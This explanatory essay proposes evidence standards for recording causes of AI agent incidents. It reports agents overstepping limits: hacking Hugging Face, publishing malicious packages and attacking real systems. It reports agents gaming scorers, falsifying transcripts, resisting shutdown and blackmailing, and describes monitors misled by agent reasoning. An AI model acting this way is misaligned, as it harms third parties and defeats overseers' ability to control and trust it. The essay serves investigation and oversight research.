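This depends on the admission really being against the developer's interest. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A story about models too capable to contain can advertise them. If a developer would announce misalignment in 30% of the cases where the set-up was at fault, the odds after an admission fall to 0.4 / 0.3, or a 57% probability.

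Some of OpenAI's later disclosures reflect badly on the company. Its technical report acknowledges that training had rewarded earlier cheating. It also describes an alert on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious network activity to test agents using an improvised message board and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop. Other statements in the report favour the company. It calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" and reports that models compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products. That comparison comes from preliminary experiments, and the METR and Redwood investigators did not check it. An editor should grade such statements individually, since one document can contain both damaging admissions and untested reassurance.

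Three days after OpenAI first acknowledged its role, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still promising a technical report and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. Anyone who filled in the cause field that week was relying on an unfinished investigation and should have marked the entry as provisional.

### Government tests and outside investigations

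Unlike a list of incidents, a government test report can show how often nothing went wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 122 test runs in late July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

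AISI does not sell models, but it has an interest in defending its own test design. It disclosed that some prompts were misconfigured, but argued that this did not fully explain the behaviour because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Another laboratory could strengthen that finding by repeating the test with correct prompts throughout. The 8% figure would still apply only to models running without their usual safeguards.

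Outside investigators often have to choose between independence and access. The research laboratory Transluce used public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and found agents probing public data providers for security holes. No developer controlled those records, which showed this kind of activity in March 2026, two months before the earliest case previously known. But Transluce had no transcripts, and it could use shared targets, tactics and timing to link only two of three such episodes to OpenAI's agents.

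Investigators with access to both the transcripts and the model can examine the agent's written reasons and test how it behaves under other conditions. Their report can still be misleading if the developer selects the transcripts or edits the findings. To guard against this, investigators can choose their own sample, check it against a separate record and publish the terms of their access.

### Who broke into Hugging Face

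In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The agents should have been isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

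Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. They gathered this evidence before anyone told them whose agents were involved, so the match is much stronger evidence than if the two companies had repeated the same story. The transcripts are a third line of evidence because they contain the agents' plans and commands.

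The accounts differ on details. Wijk and colleagues write that one agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. An editor can leave this difference unresolved and still give the attribution to OpenAI's agents a 1.

### Why the agents did it

The three competing accounts of the motive rest on different evidence.

| Account | Main first-hand evidence | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs and about 17,600 recovered actions | Stealing the test solutions |
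| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files | Mainly learning how the scorer worked, in order to fool it |
| OpenAI | Its own transcripts, logs and training records | Looking up solutions, and trying to satisfy a check that the scorer did not make |

Hugging Face's investigators inferred the motive from what the agents did. They present it as a belief in the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), and note that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. But an agent might download such a dataset either to copy an answer or to learn how the scorer had treated earlier attempts, and Hugging Face's evidence does little to distinguish these motives.

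Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' stated reasons. They used AI tools to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

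The sample also covers only agents that joined an attack already under way. The search for Hugging Face credentials began two days earlier, when one agent tried to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. The agents that started the search may have had different reasons from the hundreds that joined later. If so, a record with a single "motive" field would be wrong whichever account it followed.

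OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions "a primary driver". However, most agents already had the correct flag and wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because they had used a forbidden shortcut. This favours the METR and Redwood explanation, since agents that already had the answer had less reason to steal it. A worked solution might still have shown them an acceptable method.

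The three accounts disagree about the agents' motive, but all describe agents trying to pass a test by means its designers had not intended. The instructions limited each agent to a specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If a database's definition of misalignment includes knowingly exceeding the limits of a task, the evidence supports misalignment whichever motive is right. The motive matters more if the definition requires a goal beyond the assigned task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents risked failure on their own tasks to help the "collective", which may point to such a goal.

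There are rival explanations for part of the behaviour. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were therefore under pressure from tasks that were often impossible, in a weakly isolated environment. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, so they may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention this possibility but did not investigate it. The record should list the faulty set-up as a contributing cause alongside misalignment.

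### What the METR and Redwood investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, from 29 July to 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. At first they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 that matched a simple search for use of the main message board. To test completeness, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, an estimate that few outside investigations can make.

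OpenAI controlled much of the inquiry. It set the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and they had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They could therefore report the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not test whether the same model would attack again under different instructions.

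The investigators acknowledge worrying that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Any organisation that depends on a developer's invitation has this conflict of interest, even if it accepts no money.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too long for three people to read. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One analysis agent's account of an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face repository did not make clear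 that the agent it was studying had been deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

"About 1,300 transcripts reviewed" therefore does not mean that people read them all. An incident record should state how much of the analysis people checked against the original text. A second analysis by another developer's model, or a close human reading of a small random sample, would strengthen the findings about motive.

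Agents had also partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, and OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But skilful falsification would be the hardest to detect, so the true share may be higher.

A full log still deserves a higher rank than a screenshot because it contains far more that an editor can check. Its rank should also depend on whether the agent could alter the log. If so, the log is partly the agent's own account, and the editor should look for a matching record elsewhere before relying on a disputed passage. Hugging Face's server logs provide a matching record for much of the attack, but there is none for the agents' written reasoning, which is the evidence that the dispute over motive depends on.

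## Tests that separate misalignment from malfunction

A complete, untampered log of everything an agent wrote and did may not reveal the cause of an incident. If an agent writes that it is in a simulation and then attacks a real company, it may have been honestly mistaken, which is a malfunction. Or it may have adopted that belief because it let the agent carry on, which several definitions would class as misalignment. The log could look the same in both cases, so a more reliable source would not help distinguish them.

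Evidence supports misalignment only as far as it is more probable under misalignment than under its rivals. Against malfunction, its strength is the ratio

P(evidence | misalignment) / P(evidence | malfunction)

If the evidence is about as likely under misalignment as under malfunction (a likelihood ratio close to 1), an editor's estimate should stay where it was. To change that estimate, investigators need a test whose result would probably differ depending on which explanation is true.

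An editor who takes a harmful act as proof of a harmful aim overlooks other causes, such as a malfunction, that could produce the same act. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made the same kind of error during AISI's tests in July 2026, when it attacked a software maintainer whom it took for a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the case, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file named CLAUDE.md. They call the inference invalid because a human who uses an AI coding assistant could have the same file.

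### Anthropic's July and September explanations

Anthropic published its first account of its own incidents on 30 July 2026, a week after it began searching 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It had found three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test).

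There were decent grounds for this. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and had not limited where they could look for the flag. Attacking a system was the assigned task, and such exercises often include realistic details. The models also kept writing that what they found was part of the exercise, and none of them seemed to pursue a goal of its own.

One passage in Mythos 5's reasoning fits this account poorly. Early in the run, the model wrote that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026. Anthropic published this passage in July and conceded that the model's conduct was less than ideal regardless of what it believed.

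A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as an operational failure combined with two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It listed several open questions, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July reading. The company conceded that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs because it had judged them "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and "biased reasoning", its term for interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified the models' actions.

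Both readings of the Mythos 5 incident came from the same transcript, in which the model wrote that it was in a simulation. An honestly mistaken model would write this, and so would a model that had argued itself into the belief. In July, Anthropic took the statement as a report of what the model believed. By September, it had run experiments to test whether that belief explained the model's actions.

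### Could Mythos 5 tell that the internet was real?

The incident began when Mythos 5 read in the fictional company's files that an employee regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had yet registered that package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious code under the package's name and wait for the employee's machine to install it. It looked for a phone number to register an email account, tried to find money to buy one, and eventually used a disposable email service. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all of them probably security vendors' scanners. One leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the vendor's live database.

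If the model couldn't recognise the real internet, the cause would be a malfunction. Anthropic tested this by showing separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the preceding context and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged the output real for only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

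The gap is strong evidence against inability, because the same model could read the same evidence correctly. It is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because Anthropic asked the separate instances directly, whereas the model in the incident had to raise the question itself. The separate instances also had not seen the false assurance that there was no internet access. A careful human who had received that assurance would be more likely to read an ambiguous web page as part of the exercise than someone who saw only the page. Some of the gap may therefore come from the faulty set-up.

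Anthropic also cautions that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, so a chain of thought can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the model. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

A sincere but biased chain of thought can still mislead a reader. When Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the stated reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human editors may be misled just as easily, so it makes sense to form a view from the actions before reading the agent's reasons.

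### Did the belief explain the behaviour?

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. This favours the view that Mythos 5 had some awareness of the danger when it chose its plan and later lost it, because a model that had failed to recognise the risk should have rarely acknowledged it from the start.

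The answers don't show that the model was weighing the danger while it worked, since a question can prompt a new thought. Asking "What's going on?" also often produced a different answer from asking "Are you connected to the real internet?" When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

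Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. But they may not be lies either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post about investigating such behaviour, raises the possibility that a model holds a belief at one point in a text and not at another. If so, there may be no single answer to what Mythos 5 "really" believed.

Resampling gets around some of this, because it measures what the model does. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic added such signs, including genuine-looking security certificates, at two points in the transcript and let the model continue for five turns. At the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the edits raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might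 be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

This is the best evidence in Anthropic's assessment against the July explanation, which predicted a drop that did not occur. It doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which the model noticed the signs but still thought a simulation likely enough to continue. Anthropic adds that edited transcripts and simulated tool outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. The model may also have been continuing behaviour already present earlier in the transcript, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often it would start such an attack from scratch.

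Anthropic then removed the ambiguity by adding a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these runs, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is evidence against the idea that the model was willing to attack systems it knew for certain were real. It does not separate honest error from biased reasoning, because an honestly mistaken model would stop once it learned the host was real, and a biased model might also stop if it could no longer justify continuing.

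In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. This fits recklessness, since the model obeyed an instruction when it was recent but became less likely to obey it within a few turns. It fits malfunction almost as well, because a model that gives too little weight to earlier text would show the same decline without any preference for finishing the task. To tell the two apart, a test could place an instruction that doesn't affect the task's success, such as a formatting rule,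 at the same distances. If compliance with the formatting rule declined just as fast, poor retention would be the better explanation.

The reminder also differs from what Anthropic told Mythos 5 at the start of the exercise, "You have no internet access", which describes the environment and forbids nothing. In its August guidance, Anthropic tells evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The model had no stated limit to break in the original run, so it contravened a limit only if it crossed one that any competent participant should have inferred. Looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number is well outside what such an exercise normally involves.

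### Looking inside the model

If Mythos 5 doubted that the environment was simulated but did not write this down, its internal activations might still show the doubt. Anthropic looked for it with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of text. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing a simulation and 8.2% in comparable sentences.

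These results only slightly support hidden doubt, because autoencoders can invent content and the second tool outputs scores for single words. In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's benign reading is that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool described that text. An editor should not raise a grade on this kind of evidence alone.

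Anthropic's researchers say they trust chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. But both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and relying on them led to the July mistake. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides. By that standard, the unchanged 45% is a better basis for a grade than any single percentage from one classifier.

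### The other models responded differently

Tests that found misalignment in every model would be of little use. Anthropic's tests gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that the site was real. When asked, it confirmed this in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also said that it was authorised to access the system.

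Adding a registration record for a years-old business barely changed how often Opus 4.7 engaged the site (about 69% of runs before and 67% after). Adding a banner that said access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was read-only. A forceful note from the user reduced the rate to zero. The belief that mattered was therefore about permission, and correcting it largely corrected the behaviour, as one would expect if the behaviour came from a mistake.

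The mistake was still careless. In re-runs, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it answered in every sample that nobody had. A definition of misalignment that requires knowingly violating the user's intent would probably exclude this case, but Anthropic's definition includes it as recklessness.

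The third incident shows that good behaviour in a log can also mislead. An internal research model had broken into a real company's system, recognised the company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic counted this among its reasons for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Stopping at that point had been lucky, though Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

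Another change to the same transcript suggests that the set-up contributed to the model's behavior. The model's assigned target had shut down automatically, which made the task impossible, and the model had then started searching the internet. Anthropic re-ran the transcript with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every re-run, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. A record of this incident should list the impossible task as a contributing cause, whatever grade the misalignment explanation receives.

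### AISI's test with a different incident

AISI gave the models internet access on purpose, so the misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises cannot explain what happened in AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The worst was the attack on the maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point in that attack's transcript just before the model submitted its malicious code. A model normally receives a summary when a long session exceeds its memory, and they edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment. When asked, the model said more often than not, after about four edits, that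 an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits.

An honestly mistaken model should not behave this way, because the information that led it to the right answer when asked should also have stopped it from attacking. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attacks fell to 3 in 25 runs. Those three are hard to interpret because the added section contradicted other parts of the summary. The model discussed the contradiction in its reasoning in at least one run, so confusion may have contributed.

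The direction of a model's errors can also help separate misalignment from malfunction. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each appeared. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Random mistakes should sometimes favor the other conclusion, so this pattern suggests a bias, though not necessarily one that comes from a wish to continue. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Investigators could check for this habit by asking the model about environments where it has no task to finish, since the habit would produce the same one-sided errors there.

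Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested, which may partly explain its restraint. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its result to be reliable. Suspicion of a test can therefore bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested or do harm because it thinks nothing is real.

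Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. That is sensible for these two incidents, since Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. AISI's work is a partial check on Anthropic's conclusions, because AISI used its own incident and experiments but the two organisations shared and discussed their findings as they went.

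### Where the disposition came from

Evidence that a model has a disposition doesn't necessarily show how the model acquired it. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded the habit, the rate should have risen.

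Anthropic did find a likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. A checkpoint from midway through training averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained from the same checkpoint with more of these exercises averaged 2.8.

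Another possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exploitable environments, and that model carried out a simplified, simulated version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs. None of the company's production models did. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

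An editor can grade the evidence for misalignment without knowing the root cause. They can find good evidence that an agent acted recklessly and still enter "unknown" for how it became reckless, just as investigators can establish that a driver fell asleep without knowing why.

### When closer study clears the model

In a 2025 experiment, AI models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the instructions gave priority to the shutdown, the models stopped resisting.

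The test works because clearer instructions give a confused model a reason to comply, but give no such reason to a model trying to preserve itself. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for continuing that affects behavior only when the instructions are ambiguous. But a preference that disappears after one clear instruction is much less worrying than the one in Mythos 5, which disappeared after a reminder but returned within three turns.

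The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs when faced with deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the rate to 18%, which is still high, so an apparently minor part of the set-up had produced most of the effect.

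Ten selected examples cannot show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, and whether a case counts as innocent depends on how misalignment is defined. One of the ten involves an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The post attributes its overly aggressive actions to an excessive drive to complete the user's task, but Anthropic cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier form of the misalignment it found in Mythos 5. The post uses "misalignment" for cases where the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and "mistake" for harm it did not realise it was causing. A drive that overrides caution does not fit clearly into either category.

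The post and the research paper it accompanies call this method model forensics. Investigators read the chain of thought for possible motives, predict how the model would behave under each one, and then change the situation to see which prediction holds. In one of the paper's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to commit a small change to a software library. Existing errors in the library blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the block, against its instructions, without fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

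The model cheated less as the number of errors fell, which is what we would expect if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised against fixing the errors, though it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. Both results favour a deliberate shortcut. The researchers then let the model choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. If it was hiding its conduct, it should have preferred a narrow review after cheating, but it didn't. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

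The last step is the weakest, as the post acknowledges. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the review options, or not been inclined to hide a shortcut it knew the user would reject. Failing to find a cover-up is good evidence against misalignment only if a misaligned model would probably have attempted one.

Nobody yet knows how often such methods give the right answer, because the true motive is normally unknown. The post proposes testing them on models whose motives the experimenters have set. In one proposed test, an agent has to repay a friend using the friend's email address, and a lookalike address differs from it by one letter. One copy of the model has secret instructions to send the money to the lookalike. For the other copy, the researchers replace the real address with the lookalike throughout its context, so it sends the money there in good faith. A sound investigation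 should find that only the first copy misdirected the money on purpose. Error rates from such trials would help an editor judge how far to trust a forensic finding, but no investigation described here includes them.

Forensics also requires that investigators be able to reproduce the incident. At a minimum, they need the saved message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live outside services, they may also have to simulate those services' responses. For the Replit deletion and most other incidents known from the press, outsiders have neither the message history nor the files.

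### METR's questions for investigators

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered. The table lists them alongside what Anthropic had reported about its own incidents by September 2026.

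| METR's question | Anthropic's findings |
|---|---|
| Which models, conditions and safeguards were involved? | Four models, in exercises built by one partner, without the usual cyber safeguards |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop? | Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects less often after committing to its plan |
| Did the agent actively deceive people? | No attempts to conceal evidence or evade oversight |
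| Did different instances collude? | No sign of coordination |
| Would it have done worse in other circumstances? | Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | No definitive root cause |
| Did the behaviour emerge suddenly? | Milder forms had appeared in earlier models |
| Would the planned fixes address the cause? | More alignment training reduced biased reasoning in simulations |

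The 82% figure needs careful interpretation because the software running those simulations was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The comparison with Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33%) is more useful than the 82% alone, although Anthropic has reservations about how precisely the test ranks its models.

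METR's list of questions covers the cause of an incident more fully than any field in the existing incident databases, but it is based on the assumption that the agent misbehaved. It would be better with an added question about what a confused or badly instructed agent would have done in the same situation. To answer the existing questions, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not run the main model involved, so they could not do any of the resampling tests described above.

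Anthropic has agreed to much of this access for its own incidents. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published either review by early December 2026. It published two other documents about Anthropic that autumn, but neither is an investigation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

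Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it. The resampling results are harder for outsiders to check. For the PyPI incident, they still come only from the developer, which chose the edits, ran the model and built the graders.

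## Which evidence should permit which grade

Few incidents will get the kind of testing that Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 attack. Editors still have to fill in the cause field for the rest, so they need a rule for how strong a grade each kind of evidence can support. The best-developed precedent comes from drug safety. A patient who starts an antibiotic and breaks out in a rash may be reacting to the drug, the infection or another medicine. Doctors report such cases, and assessors who never met the patient grade how likely the drug is to have caused the reaction.

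### Six categories and ten questions

The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, has six categories. A report should reasonably meet all the criteria for its category.

| Category | What the report has to show |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; a plausible response when the patient stops the drug; a specific, recognised medical event; if necessary, the event returns when the patient takes the drug again |
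| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes are unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information about stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other causes are plausible |
| Unclassified | Assessors need more data, or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

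Two of these criteria limit how high a case can be graded. If nobody recorded what happened when the patient stopped the drug, the case cannot rise above "possible", however suspicious the timing. A grade of "certain" requires an event as distinctive as grey baby syndrome, a reaction associated with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, so an ordinary headache can never qualify, even if it returns every time the patient takes the drug. The WHO-UMC guidance acknowledges that very few reports will be "certain" and describes those few as especially valuable.

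In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues replaced the overall judgement with ten questions. The table gives the points as they appear in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs. "Do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
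| Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 |
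| Did it vary in severity with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". For example, a rash scores 7, which is "probable", if it is of a known type (1 point), followed the drug (2), cleared up when the patient stopped (1), had no other apparent cause (2), and was well documented (1). If the patient takes the drug again and the rash returns, the total rises to 9, which is "definite".

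Points gained on some questions can also offset points lost on others. If another disease could have caused the reaction, the case loses one point, but it still reaches 9 if every other answer except the one to the placebo question implicates the drug. Naranjo's scoring would grade it "definite", whereas the WHO-UMC criteria would exclude it from "certain" because another explanation remains.

On a points scale, an editor could add up a clear screenshot, an earlier incident with the same model and an owner's confirmation, and grade an AI incident "probable misalignment" even though nobody had checked whether a malfunction caused it. Minimum requirements like those of the WHO-UMC system prevent that.

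### How well assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Naranjo and colleagues' study, two physicians and four pharmacists first graded 63 published cases using only short definitions of the four grades. Any two of them chose the same grade in 41% to 57% of cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later they graded the same cases with the questionnaire, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, with kappas of 0.69 to 0.86.

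Other teams have not matched those figures. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) gave 48 hospital cases to four experienced assessors. For each case, two assessors used the WHO-UMC categories and two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. The pairs agreed on 34 cases with the WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61) and 22 with the Liverpool tool (kappa 0.27). In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) had a pharmacist and three pharmacy students assess 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital by ten methods. The WHO-UMC system tied for the best kappa, at only 0.36, and Naranjo's questionnaire reached 0.20.

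How well the questions fit the problem seems to matter more than how detailed the procedure is. In a study that LiverTox cites, two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver injuries. They agreed on 45% of cases with Naranjo's general questionnaire (kappa 0.17) and 72% with RUCAM (kappa 0.71), a rival scale that LiverTox rates as better at identifying liver cases. An AI incident database that borrowed a general questionnaire would probably have the same trouble.

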